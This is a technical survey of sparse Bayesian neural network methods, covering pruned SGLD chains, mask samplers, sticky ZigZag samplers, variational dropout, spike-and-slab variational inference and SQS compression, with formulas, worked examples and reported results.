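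After the chain finishes, the smallest weights in each saved draw are removed, up to a ratio chosen in advance, and an optimiser retrains the rest. Each draw therefore has its own mask. Retraining turns each draw into a MAP estimate for its reduced network, so it is no longer a posterior draw. The paper argues that retraining makes up for the small number of draws.

The experiments tested the ingredients separately on a pre-transformer language model, averaging ten draws each time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the actual next word.

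| Procedure | Weights kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD only | 100% | 78.9 |
| SGLD, prune, retrain | 10% | 89.4 |
| SGLD with group prior | 100% | 86.9 |
| SGLD with group prior, prune | 10% | 94.7 |
| SGLD with group prior, retrain | 100% | 69.1 |
| SGLD with group prior, prune, retrain | 10% | 69.5 |

Without retraining, the group prior makes the samples worse. With retraining, it gives the best result, and removing 90% of the weights then worsens that result by only 0.4 points. Much of this performance therefore comes from retraining rather than the sampler. In a test on a larger model, four independently optimised networks did slightly better than four from SGLD under the same prior and pruning, with a perplexity of 66.7 against 68.7. SGLD took about 30% less training time because all four of its networks came from one run.

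#### Sampling again after the cut

A simpler design samples the dense network, scores each weight from its sampled values, removes the low-scoring weights and starts a new chain on the rest. The second chain restores the spread of the surviving weights, which Zhang and Ou's retraining loses. But it uses a single mask, as the chains of Vadera and colleagues do, so it discards the first chain's uncertainty about which weights to keep.

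It is less obvious how to score the weights, because the draws give each weight both a mean and a spread. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared scores for networks trained by variational inference, which also gives each weight both. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network contains a small subnetwork that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone. To find one, they trained an image classifier, removed the weakest 20% of its remaining weights, reset the survivors to their starting values and repeated this through 20 levels of sparsity, until about 1.2% of the weights remained.

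Scoring weights by the size of their mean worked about as well as dividing the mean by the spread. A third score, which favoured keeping weights with a large spread, did badly on a vision transformer. The mean therefore seems to provide most of the useful information, which supports removing weights by magnitude in the sampling methods. The evidence comes from one data set, and Kuhn and colleagues leave open whether it carries over to MCMC. For earlier interest in the same question about lottery tickets, they cite *Bayes Always Wins the Lottery in Monte Carlo*, a 2025 manuscript by Marsh, Ergun and Kuruoglu.

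### Learning a penalty and learning a mask

A penalty controls how strongly the algorithm pushes a weight towards zero, while a mask determines whether the weight is kept. The adaptive method and its preconditioned version learn the penalties. Ke and Fan also learn them, choosing between two possible strengths, while Zhang and Ou fix the penalty in advance. In all four cases the mask comes from a threshold outside the probability model, and the user either sets the final sparsity or tunes a cut-off that leads to it. A sparsity of 90% in these experiments is therefore the user's choice, and finding out how many weights the task needs requires comparing accuracy at several such settings.

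Zhang and Ou come closest to a collection of masks, since each draw has its own. The share of their networks that keep a given weight is the share of draws in which that weight ranked among the largest 10%. This is not the weight's inclusion probability, and it would change if the user chose to keep a different percentage.

A method can also sample masks directly. *Exploration and Estimation for Model Compression* (2021) uses SGHMC to draw whole subnetworks from a distribution, re-estimates the distribution to produce better ones, and repeats. It learns a distribution over subnetworks rather than using a penalty on each weight as a proxy for whether to keep it. Because that distribution is tuned to find good subnetworks, it does not necessarily give each mask its posterior probability.

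The difference matters most when the data don't determine which weight to keep, as when two inputs carry the same information. A sampler over masks can alternate between the inputs from draw to draw, but a settled penalty cannot. It can favour one input for the rest of the run or shrink both weights moderately, and a magnitude cut then keeps whichever weight happens to be larger.

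## How can a sampler set weights to exactly zero?

The samplers described so far replace the point mass at zero with a smooth penalty, because a point mass has no gradient. They also add Gaussian noise at each step, so a weight has probability zero of landing on exactly zero, and a weight that started there would move away at the next step.

Making the smooth spike very narrow does not solve the problem. A Laplace spike with a scale of 0.001 pulls on a weight with a strength of 1,000, so a Langevin sampler has to take steps of about 0.001 or less to follow it. A random walk needs on the order of a million such steps to cover a distance of one. For this reason, Bierkens, Grazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Sticky PDMP samplers for sparse and local inference problems*, expect general gradient-based samplers to do badly on such spikes.

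A sampler can keep exact zeros in two ways. It can either store the mask as a separate list of switches and update it by a method that needs no gradient of the prior, or move the weights along continuous paths and hold each weight at zero for a while whenever its path reaches zero.

### Sampling the mask

Kong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Bayesian Neural Networks*, built a sampler with one switch for each hidden unit. Switching off a unit removes all its weights at once, so what remains is a smaller dense network that runs faster without special software. Their prior makes each further unit in a layer less probable than the last, and the penalty grows with the number of training examples. The improved version by Kong, Yang and colleagues (2023), also called *Masked Bayesian Neural Networks*, repeats the following cycle:

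1. Keep the mask fixed and update the weights with HMC, SGLD or SGHMC. The data inform only the weights of active units, and the other weights follow their prior.
2. Toss a fair coin to choose between a "birth", which switches units on, and a "death", which switches units off. Draw the number of units to switch, up to a preset maximum.
3. For a birth, pick inactive units with equal probability. For a death, pick active units with probability proportional to $e^{-|g_j|/2}$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the log posterior with respect to the switch of unit $j$, treated for this purpose as a continuous number.
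4. Accept the new mask $m^*$ in place of the current mask $m$ with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(m^*\mid\theta,\mathcal D)}{p(m\mid\theta,\mathcal D)}\cdot\frac{q(m\mid m^*)}{q(m^*\mid m)}\right),$$
where $q(m^*\mid m)$ is the probability of proposing $m^*$ from $m$. Otherwise keep $m$.

Step 4 is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Its second fraction corrects for proposals that favour some masks over others, so the gradient in step 3 can guide the search without changing the distribution that the chain targets. With this guidance, a unit with a gradient of 0.5 is about 116 times as likely to be chosen for removal as one with a gradient of 10.

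In the regression experiments, the network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which gives $2^{2000}$ possible masks, or about $10^{602}$. A well-known proposal for such problems weights every nearby mask by the square root of its posterior probability. Each step of the chain would then require evaluating the network on the data 2,000 times, once for each mask that differs by one switch. A faster version estimates all these probabilities from one gradient, but Kong and colleagues found the estimates inaccurate, because switching a unit off is a large change and the network does not respond to it smoothly.

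The weights also make it hard to add or remove units. When the sampler proposes to remove a unit, the other weights keep the values they took while that unit was active, so the fit can get worse even if the smaller network would do as well after some adjustment. When it proposes to add a unit, it draws the unit's weights from a heavy-tailed prior, and these rarely improve the predictions. The 2022 version used the gradient to choose which units to add as well as which to remove. Kong and colleagues later stopped using it for additions, because the data contain no information about the weights of inactive units and so give no reason to prefer one unit over another.

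To test the choice, they ran all nine combinations of three selection rules for births with the same three for deaths. Choosing births with equal probability and deaths by the gradient rule cut the number of active units fastest during burn-in, the early part of a run that is thrown away. This comparison measures how soon a chain reaches a small network, but a chain could get there quickly and then stay with one mask. Their main theorem shows that the posterior concentrates around the true function at nearly the best possible rate as data accumulate, but a chain that mixes poorly may never visit most of that posterior.

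### Switching thousands of single weights

Switching single weights on and off takes far more switches. Atchadé and Wang (2021), in *A Fast Asynchronous MCMC Sampler for Sparse Bayesian Inference*, sample these switches in a LeNet-5, a small image classifier with 298,650 parameters in their version. The network multiplies each weight by its switch, so a weight that is switched off has no effect on the predictions. The sampler still stores a value for that weight, drawn from a narrow bell curve. Every stored value therefore has a smooth density, while the products that the network uses have exactly the posterior that the weights would have under a prior with a point mass at zero.

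To update one switch exactly, the sampler compares the likelihood of the data with the weight on and off. Atchadé and Wang replace this comparison with an estimate from a single gradient, so they can update hundreds of switches in parallel. In a logistic regression with 5,000 inputs, the exact sampler took 1,233 seconds, the parallel one took 143, and a version with small data batches took 19.

However, the chain no longer targets the exact posterior. Atchadé and Wang approximate the gain in log likelihood from including weight $j$ by $\theta_jG_j+\tfrac12\theta_j^2G_j^2$, where $G_j$ is the gradient of the log likelihood with respect to $\theta_j$. In linear regression the second-order term is negative, and they deliberately reverse its sign to make the update more sensitive to useful weights.

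The settings of the LeNet-5 run also make some switches hard to turn off. The estimated gain can never fall below $-\tfrac12$, so the data can do little to turn a weight off. The stored values of unused weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, so a weight much larger than that almost certainly came from the slab. With these settings, the update rule keeps a weight above about 0.36 in absolute value switched on almost regardless of the data, until the weight drifts below that size. Atchadé and Wang call the experiment exploratory and say they cannot guarantee that the chain mixed. They do prove fast mixing for linear regression, under conditions on the sample size and on how correlated the inputs are.

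### The ZigZag process

A piecewise deterministic Markov process (PDMP) moves along a fixed course and changes direction at random times. In the ZigZag process, every weight moves at constant speed, either up or down. Let $U(\theta)$ be the negative log posterior and $v_j$ the velocity of weight $j$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The weight reverses direction at the rate

$$\lambda_j=\max\Big(v_j\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial\theta_j},\,0\Big).$$

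The rate is zero while the weight moves towards higher posterior probability. While it moves towards lower probability, the rate is higher where the slope is steeper. With these rates, the share of time the path spends in any region equals that region's posterior probability. The sampler takes samples from the path at random times because the turning points are too often far out in the tails.

For example, a single weight with a standard normal posterior has $U=\theta^2/2$. If it leaves zero moving upwards, then after $t$ time units it is at position $t$ and reverses direction at rate $t$. On average, it reverses at a position of about 1.25. It cannot reverse again before it returns to zero, because it is moving towards higher probability, so the round trip takes about 2.5 time units on average.

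### Freezing and thawing

Bierkens and colleagues add one rule to this process. When the path of a weight reaches zero, the weight stops there, and after a random time it moves on in its old direction. The other weights keep moving. Write $w$ for the prior inclusion probability (the $\pi$ of the earlier formulas), to keep it apart from the number $\pi$ in the normal density. The waiting time has an exponential distribution with rate

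$$r=\frac{w}{1-w}\,p_{\text{slab}}(0),$$

and its mean is $1/r$. Nothing in this rate needs tuning. The share of time that a weight spends at zero estimates the posterior probability that it is zero, and one minus that share is its inclusion probability.

With a standard normal slab, $p_{\text{slab}}(0)$ is 0.399, so a weight stays frozen for 22.6 time units on average at $w=0.1$ and for 5.8 at $w=0.3$. If the data carry no information about the weight, it moves for an average of 2.5 time units between visits to zero. At $w=0.1$ it therefore spends $22.6/(22.6+2.5)=90\%$ of its time at zero, which matches its prior probability of being zero.

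The data affect the time between visits to zero, but not the waiting time. Visits are rare when the likelihood keeps the path away from zero. The table shows this for one weight, with the data described by the posterior that the weight would have if it were always in use.

| Posterior if always in use | Mean travel time between visits | Share of time at zero, $w=0.1$ | Share of time at zero, $w=0.3$ |
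|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (no information) | 2.5 | 90% | 70% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 9.3 | 71% | 39% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 3,700 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

These shares are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the same prior and data. In the middle row, the evidence about the weight is weak, so its inclusion probability depends heavily on the prior. With the same data, it is 0.29 or 0.61 depending on $w$.

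Arnstad and colleagues applied this sampler to neural networks in 2026. They divide the slab's variance by the number of inputs to the layer, which makes it narrower than a standard normal. For a layer with 50 inputs and $w=0.1$, a weight stays frozen for 3.2 time units on average instead of 22.6, but the travel time shrinks by the same factor, so the prior share at zero is still 90%. Biases and the noise level never freeze.

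Removing or restoring a weight this way causes no jump in the network's predictions, because the weight stops at zero and starts again from zero. A mask flip can cause a jump because it removes a unit at full strength. But a weight on the continuous path can leave the network only by moving all the way to zero. If the values in between fit the data badly, that may take very long, even when a network without the weight would fit well.

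Bierkens and colleagues prove that the sticky ZigZag has the spike-and-slab posterior as its long-run distribution and, under a condition on $U$, converges to it from any starting point. They also compare it with Gibbs sampling, which updates one switch at a time from its exact conditional probability. For a posterior concentrated on the empty model with $d$ unknowns, they estimate that the time to reach that model from the full model grows like $\log d$ for the sticky ZigZag and like $d\log d$ for Gibbs sampling. If only one order of removals is possible, the estimates are $d$ and $d^2$. The arguments are heuristic, and the two samplers' time units differ. Gibbs sampling cannot be used for a neural network because the exact conditional probabilities cannot be computed.

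Gibbs sampling provides a check on sticky samplers for small problems. Arnstad and colleagues ran both on five simulated regressions, each with 20 inputs, five of which mattered. The inclusion probabilities from the sticky samplers were mostly within two Monte Carlo standard deviations of the Gibbs results, with no trend in the differences.

### Finding the next turn

To simulate the ZigZag, the program must draw the time of the next turn from a rate that changes as the weights move. The standard method, called thinning, needs an upper bound on that rate. Suppose the total rate stays below 5 for the next short stretch. The program proposes turning times at a constant rate of 5, and if the true rate at a proposed time is 2, it accepts the proposal with probability 0.4. If the true rate rose to 8 during that stretch, the program would propose too few turns there, and the path would go too far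 into regions of low probability.

Nobody has a formula for such a bound for a neural network, so Arnstad and colleagues construct one numerically. They compute the rate and its slope at both ends of a short window, draw the two tangent lines, and take the highest of the two end rates and the height at which the tangents cross. This bound is valid as long as the rate does not switch between curving upwards and curving downwards inside the window, which they cannot verify for a network. The program counts a violation whenever the rate at a proposed time exceeds the bound, but it does not check the times in between.

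It detected no violations in any of the regression runs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the sticky ZigZag again detected none, but one of the two networks uses the activation $\max(0,x)$, whose kink can make the rate jump, so the tangent argument no longer applies. A count of zero doesn't prove that there were no violations, but it is reassuring for smooth networks, where a serious violation would probably show up at some of the many proposed times.

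The bound also accounts for much of the computation. Each window takes at least one gradient over the full data and one Hessian–vector product, which gives the slope of the rate. Arnstad and colleagues calculate that a turn would take about four gradients if the rate were constant, and each turn reverses the direction of a single weight. Ten million gradients would therefore give only about 430 turns per weight in a network with 5,852 parameters. An HMC step, by contrast, uses each gradient to move all the weights at once.

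### Small batches

In principle, a ZigZag sampler can use one training example at a time and still target the exact posterior, and Bierkens and colleagues show that this also holds for the sticky version. This requires a bound that exceeds the turning rate computed from any single example. For a neural network, finding such a bound numerically would take at least as much computation as a pass through the full data.

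Arnstad and colleagues therefore give up exactness on MNIST. They draw a new batch of 1,024 images for each window and treat it as if it were the whole data set, which biases the result. On four small regression data sets, they found no systematic difference in predictive performance between batches of 32 and full-data runs. This is a weak test, though, because the two runs could have quite different inclusion probabilities and still predict about equally well.

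### Do the chains converge?

Arnstad and colleagues ran four chains per sampler, each started from a different MAP estimate, on the Boston Housing data, which has about 500 records. They used a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units (752 parameters) and a medium one with three such layers (5,852 parameters). The table gives two standard diagnostics for the estimated noise level in the house prices. $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is 1.00 when the chains agree. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chains' correlated draws. Arnstad and colleagues take $\hat R\le1.01$ and an effective sample size above 400 as signs of convergence.

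| Network | Sampler | $\hat R$ | Effective sample size | Per 10 million gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No-U-Turn, dense | 1.00 | 4,854 | 12,965 |
| Small | ZigZag, dense | 1.00 | 2,362 | 591 |
| Small | Sticky ZigZag, $w=0.3$ | 1.00 | 2,763 | 691 |
| Small | Sticky ZigZag, $w=0.1$ | 1.00 | 2,236 | 559 |
| Small | Sticky Boomerang, $w=0.1$ | 1.04 | 62 | 16 |
| Medium | No-U-Turn, dense | 1.00 | 1,624 | 2,276 |
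| Medium | ZigZag, dense | 1.03 | 173 | 43 |
| Medium | Sticky ZigZag, $w=0.3$ | 1.04 | 67 | 17 |
| Medium | Sticky ZigZag, $w=0.1$ | 1.03 | 109 | 27 |
| Medium | Sticky Boomerang, $w=0.1$ | 1.79 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The No-U-Turn sampler is a form of HMC that chooses the length of its own paths. Per gradient, it produced about 20 times as many effective draws as the dense ZigZag on the small network and about 50 times as many on the medium one. Both sampled the same posterior, so this is a fair comparison of their efficiency. The true gap is somewhat wider, because the gradient count leaves out the Hessian–vector products. The sticky ZigZag can't be compared in this way because the No-U-Turn sampler cannot handle a point mass.

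On the medium network, the ZigZag chains ended at about the same noise level from all four starting points, but they moved slowly, and Arnstad and colleagues do not claim that the chains converged. The test error settled much sooner than the noise level.

Sparsity did not noticeably improve mixing. At both values of $w$, the sticky ZigZag did about as well as the dense ZigZag on the small network and worse on the medium one, even though it froze most of the weights. The comparison used one data split and four chains per sampler, so small differences mean little.

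The Boomerang sampler moves along ellipses centred on the MAP estimate rather than along straight lines. The size of the ellipses depends on a Gaussian approximation to the posterior at that estimate. When the approximation is good, the sampler rarely needs to turn. On the medium network it failed with and without stickiness. With stickiness and $w=0.1$, its 16,000 draws carried about as much information as six independent draws, and each chain stayed near its own MAP estimate.

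Arnstad and colleagues trace this to overfitting. A MAP estimate that fits the training data too closely underestimates the noise, which makes the data seem to determine the weights more precisely than they do. The bell curve is then too narrow, and the Boomerang moves in small orbits around its starting point. All four MAP estimates underestimated the noise. From there, the noise level rose to a common value in the ZigZag and No-U-Turn chains, but only part of the way in the Boomerang chains.

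These diagnostics cover the noise level and the test error, but not whether the chains agree on which weights are in use. Each chain explores the neighbourhood of its own MAP estimate, so a single chain is unlikely to visit several separate modes of the posterior. The MNIST runs include no evidence of convergence. The larger of the two networks has about 270,000 parameters, as many as ResNet-20. Each sampler ran once for about 16 hours, and Arnstad and colleagues do not expect these chains to have converged. Letting the weights move at different speeds would probably help, because they all now move equally fast even though some have much wider posteriors than others.

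### A sticky sampler with a fixed time step

The method in *Stochastic Gradient Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo Samplers* (Fearnhead, Grazzi and colleagues, 2024) needs no rate bounds. It cuts time into steps of length $\epsilon$, picks one training example at random for each step, and keeps the turning rates from that example constant until the step ends. Freezing and thawing work almost the same way. The method is biased, with an error over a fixed stretch of time proportional to $\epsilon$.

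Using single examples always makes the sampler turn too rarely. Suppose there are two training examples, one giving a turning rate of 0 and the other a rate of 2, for an average of 1. In a step of length 0.5, the exact process turns with probability 39%, but picking one example at random gives 32%. With too few turns, the path goes too far out, and the sampled distribution has tails that are too heavy. At a step length of 0.05, the two probabilities are nearly equal, at 4.9% and 4.8%.

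The sticky ZigZag sampler is hard to destabilise because a weight moves by at most $\epsilon$ in a step, whatever the gradient. An SGLD step grows with the gradient and can diverge. With a one-hidden-layer network on the Boston data, SGLD broke down at a step size of 0.001, while the sticky ZigZag still gave a test loss close to its best. The sticky version did not predict better than the dense one there, but it did clearly better in a logistic regression with 100 observations and 100 coefficients, about half of them truly zero. Its mean squared error was 1.4, compared with about 3 for the dense samplers.

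The networks in these tests had at most 751 parameters. Fearnhead and colleagues judged them by predictive loss, so it remains unclear how accurately the time a weight spends at zero reflects its true inclusion probability. A direct comparison with the continuous-time sampler on the same network would help answer that, but Arnstad and colleagues leave it to future work.

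## How do variational methods learn sparsity without sampling the posterior?

The sticky samplers reach their limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference goes much further, but its approximation error does not shrink when the program runs for longer. It fits a simple distribution $q_\phi$ to the posterior by adjusting the settings $\phi$ to maximise the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\mathbb E_{q_\phi(\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big).$$

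The first term measures the fit to the data, and the second measures the distance from the prior. The bound and the divergence between $q_\phi$ and the true posterior add up to $\log p(\mathcal D)$, so raising the bound lowers the divergence. For each small batch, the program draws every weight as $\theta_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard normal noise, and uses the gradient to update the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$.

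With a Gaussian prior, a weight that has no effect on the fit keeps the full spread of the prior, as it does under the exact posterior. Shrinking that spread to zero would make the divergence from the prior infinite. Sparse methods therefore change the prior, the variational family $q$, or both, so that a weight can collapse to zero without too large a penalty.

### Learning a dropout rate for every weight

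Dropout sets each input of a layer to zero with probability $p$ at every training step, which keeps a network from relying too much on any one input. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each input by random noise with mean 1 and variance $\alpha=p/(1-p)$. Applying this noise to individual weights gives $\theta_j\sim\mathcal N(\mu_j,\alpha_j\mu_j^2)$. Kingma and colleagues showed in 2015 that such training is variational inference under the log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to $1/|\theta_j|$. They had trouble training with large $\alpha$ and allowed only values up to 1, which corresponds to a dropout rate of 50%.

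Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed that limit and gave every weight its own $\alpha_j$. Under the log-uniform prior, the divergence from the prior depends only on $\alpha_j$. It has no closed form, so they fitted an approximation that is accurate to within 0.009:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\alpha)\approx0.636-0.636\,S(1.873+1.487\log\alpha)+\tfrac12\log(1+1/\alpha),$$

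where $S$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The formula gives these costs in log units, each of which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability:

| Noise level $\alpha$ | Equivalent dropout rate | Cost in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.94 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.72 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.005 |

A weight with a spread of 10% of its mean ($\alpha=0.01$) has to raise the expected log likelihood of the whole training set by about 2.9 to offset its penalty. Otherwise, letting the noise grow improves the objective. At $\alpha=100$, a weight with mean 0.5 has a spread of 5, which would ruin the predictions. But the penalty depends only on $\alpha$, so the optimiser can shrink the mean to 0.001 and the spread to 0.01 without increasing it. As both approach zero, the weight's distribution collapses to a point mass at zero.

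A change of variables made the method trainable by reducing noise in the gradient. When the parameters are $\mu_j$ and $\alpha_j$, the gradient for $\mu_j$ contains the factor $1+\sqrt{\alpha_j}\,\varepsilon_j$, which has a standard deviation of 10 at $\alpha_j=100$. When the parameters are $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ instead, this factor becomes 1. After training, the user removes the weights with the highest learned dropout rates. Molchanov and colleagues reported up to 280 times fewer parameters on LeNet, a family of small digit classifiers.

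Later work found two weaknesses in variational dropout. First, its prior density $1/|\theta|$ has infinite total mass, so it is not a probability distribution. *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows* (Skaaret-Lund, Storvik and Hubin, 2023) cites a 2017 result that, with common likelihoods, the posterior is not a probability distribution either. In that case $q$ has no posterior to approximate, and the method amounts to maximum likelihood with a penalty. Second, the paper cites *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019), which found that simpler non-Bayesian pruning outperforms variational dropout on large networks.

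*Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a variant that fixes the first weakness. It gives each weight a proper Gaussian prior centred on zero, with a variance that the optimiser also fits. At the best variance, $\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2$, the cost becomes $\tfrac12\log(1+1/\alpha_j)$, which is 2.31 at $\alpha=0.01$ and 0.005 at $\alpha=100$. The incentive to collapse is almost the same as before. However, the prior now depends on the data, so the usual interpretation of a prior no longer applies.

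### Sharing a scale across a unit

Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, extended the idea to whole units and feature maps. They used the fact that the log-uniform density is a mixture of bell curves with different scales $z$:

$$\int\frac{1}{|z|}\,\mathcal N(\theta\mid0,z^2)\,dz\;\propto\;\frac{1}{|\theta|}.$$

If all the weights of a unit share one $z$, they shrink together. The optimiser fits a mean and a spread for $z$, and the squared ratio of spread to mean is the unit's dropout rate. The user sets a threshold and removes every unit whose rate exceeds it, which leaves a smaller dense network. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, the same approach also helps determine how many bits each weight needs, on the principle that the best model gives the shortest joint description of itself and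 the data.

### Fitting an inclusion probability

Hubin and Storvik (2023), in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty*, used the spike-and-slab prior with a true point mass at zero. They call the result a latent binary Bayesian neural network. The distribution $q$ has the same form as the prior, but each weight has its own fitted inclusion probability $\rho_j$ and its own fitted bell curve $\mathcal N(\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)$ in place of the slab. For a slab with variance $v$, the divergence from the prior for one weight is

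$$\rho_jC_j+\rho_j\log\frac{\rho_j}{\pi}+(1-\rho_j)\log\frac{1-\rho_j}{1-\pi},\qquad C_j=\log\frac{\sqrt v}{\sigma_j}-\frac12+\frac{\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2v}.$$

Let $G_j$ be the amount by which the expected log likelihood rises when weight $j$ is in use. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to $\rho_j$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+G_j-C_j.$$

The log odds of keeping a weight are its prior log odds, plus its improvement to the fit, minus the KL divergence from its bell curve to the slab. With $\pi=0.1$, $v=1$, $\mu_j=0.5$ and $\sigma_j=0.1$, the KL divergence is 1.93 and the prior log odds are −2.20, so the weight has to improve the fit by 4.13 to reach an inclusion probability of one half. An improvement of 2 gives a probability of 0.11, and an improvement of 8 gives 0.98. If a weight has no effect on the fit, its bell curve equals the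 slab and $\rho_j=\pi$, which matches the exact posterior.

Hubin and Storvik also put priors on $\pi$ and the slab variance in each layer. Users can average over sampled masks or keep only the weights with $\rho_j$ above one half. In early experiments, the method removed about 90% of the weights.

The random choice to keep or drop a weight has no gradient, so the original algorithm replaced it during training with a continuous number between 0 and 1. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues avoid this replacement by sampling the total input to each unit instead of its separate weights. If $o_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the previous layer, then the total, leaving out the bias, has mean $\sum_io_i\rho_i\mu_i$ and variance $\sum_io_i^2\rho_i\big(\sigma_i^2+(1-\rho_i)\mu_i^2\big)$. Both are smooth in $\rho_i$, and training no longer requires drawing large matrices of weights and keep-or-drop choices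 at every step.

*Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks* (Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti, 2023) uses one random on/off variable per unit or channel. Its slabs are a group lasso and a group horseshoe, which also shrink the weights of the units that stay. The forward pass uses the sampled on/off value, so an inactive unit contributes exactly zero, and the backward pass uses a continuous substitute. Every inclusion probability starts close to 1, so training begins with a nearly dense network.

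For fully connected networks, the fitted distribution provably concentrates around the true function as data accumulate. This result concerns the function, so it does not show that the optimiser finds the right mask.

### Comparing the evidence with and without a weight

Bayesian model reduction asks whether a simpler prior would explain the data better, and answers without training a second network. Marković, Friston and Kiebel (2023), in *Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction*, first fit independent bell curves under a plain bell-curve prior. On a scale where that prior is standard normal, removing weight $j$ changes the log evidence by approximately

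$$\Delta F_j=-\frac12\Big(\log\sigma_j^2+\frac{\mu_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}\Big).$$

Removing a weight changes the log evidence by the log of the ratio of the fitted density to the prior density, both taken at zero. For a weight with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, removal raises the log evidence by 1.8. If the mean is 0.3, removal lowers it by 2.2. The mean has to be at least 2.1 standard deviations from zero for the weight to stay, and this threshold rises to 3.0 when the standard deviation is 0.01.

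A second step adds the spike-and-slab prior. It turns $\Delta F_j$ into an inclusion probability and re-estimates the layer's share of useful weights, repeating at most four times. As more weights are removed, the rest need stronger evidence to be kept, much as with the layer rate $\pi_l$ in the adaptive method of Deng and colleagues. The step then sets weights with a probability below one half to zero. Marković and colleagues repeat this pruning at the start of nearly every epoch, for 50 epochs of 500 optimisation steps each. The pruning takes negligible time, and gradient steps were on average 30% faster than with a full horseshoe model. They tested the method on vision transformers and classical networks.

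### Staying sparse from the first step

All these methods start with a dense network or something close to it, so they save little during training. Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Bayesian Neural Networks with Sparse Subspace Variational Inference*, keep the number of active weights constant throughout:

1. Choose a random mask with the desired number of weights, and fit a mean and a spread for those weights only.
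2. After a number of gradient steps, remove a share of the active weights with the lowest scores, which combine mean and spread.
3. Activate the same number of other weights, choosing those with the largest gradients.
4. Start each new weight with a mean of zero and the average spread of the active weights in its layer or filter, then return to the gradient steps.

The starting spread matters because the gradient for a spread is proportional to the spread itself, so a weight that started with no spread would never gain any.

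The user sets the sparsity in advance, and the prior on the active weights is Gaussian. The final network has a single mask, so it has no inclusion probabilities, but training takes far fewer operations. The table gives the counts that Li and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in units of $10^{15}$ operations.

| Method | CIFAR-10: sparsity | CIFAR-10: training operations | CIFAR-100: sparsity | CIFAR-100: training operations |
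|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense variational network | 0% | 110 | 0% | 120 |
| Variational dropout | 77% | 67 | 58% | 67 |
| Deng and colleagues (sampler) | 90% | 383 | 90% | 383 |
| Kong and colleagues (sampler) | 96% | 23 | 88% | 26 |
| Li and colleagues | 95% | 5.7 | 90% | 11 |

The adaptive sampler took 67 times as many operations as sparse subspace inference on CIFAR-10 and 34 times as many on CIFAR-100. Kong and colleagues' sampler took only four times as many on CIFAR-10 and about twice as many on CIFAR-100, so sampling alone does not explain all of the adaptive sampler's extra operations.

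These counts leave out every multiplication by zero, which overstates the savings when the zeros are scattered. Jantre and colleagues count savings only from channels whose weights are all zero. By their count, a ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights removed individually still needs 99% of the dense network's operations for a prediction. Their unit-level methods removed only 21–24% of the weights but cut the operations by 14–15%. Training time on real hardware should fall somewhere between what the two counts imply.

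Variational methods also save storage. Storing a dense ResNet-20 as means and spreads takes 2.2 megabytes, while storing 100 draws takes 108 megabytes. The user can generate as many draws as they want from the means and spreads.

### Pruning and rounding together

*SQS* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies variational sparsity to much larger models. It combines pruning with quantisation, which stores each weight as one of a few shared values. The distribution $q$ sets a weight to zero with probability $1-\rho_j$ and otherwise draws it from a mixture of narrow bell curves, whose centres become the shared values. Because the exact objective is intractable, SQS evaluates the fit at the average weights and replaces the divergence with an upper bound. Using the average weights largely removes the penalty for weight noise that worsens predictions, so the fitted spreads are weak evidence of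 uncertainty. After training, SQS removes the weights with the lowest $\rho_j$, up to the number the user specified. By default, it averages predictions over four draws.

The largest test was on Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, several thousand times as many as ResNet-20. SQS kept a quarter of Llama's weights, at six bits each, and half the weights of the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. The task was SST-2, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Both models needed fine-tuning on SST-2 beforehand, and performance dropped substantially without it. The experiment therefore does not show whether the compressed models can still do other tasks.

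The reported compression ratios, 21 for Llama and 11 for Qwen, don't count the storage for the mask. Adding one bit per original weight lowers them to 12.8 and 8. Storing every weight in four bits without pruning also gives a ratio of 8, so pruning half the weights in the Qwen test saved no extra space.

SQS starts from a trained model. Every method in the main comparisons had a limit of 24 hours, and SQS ran for 11 epochs on ResNet-56. Neither figure includes the original training.

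### What the approximation gives up

Nearly all these methods treat the weights as independent, so they underestimate uncertainty. Suppose two weights each have a true posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.99, because the data determine their sum much better than their difference. The best-fitting independent Gaussians have a standard deviation of only 0.14. Wider ones would produce draws whose sum fits the data poorly, which the objective penalizes far more than missing part of the posterior.

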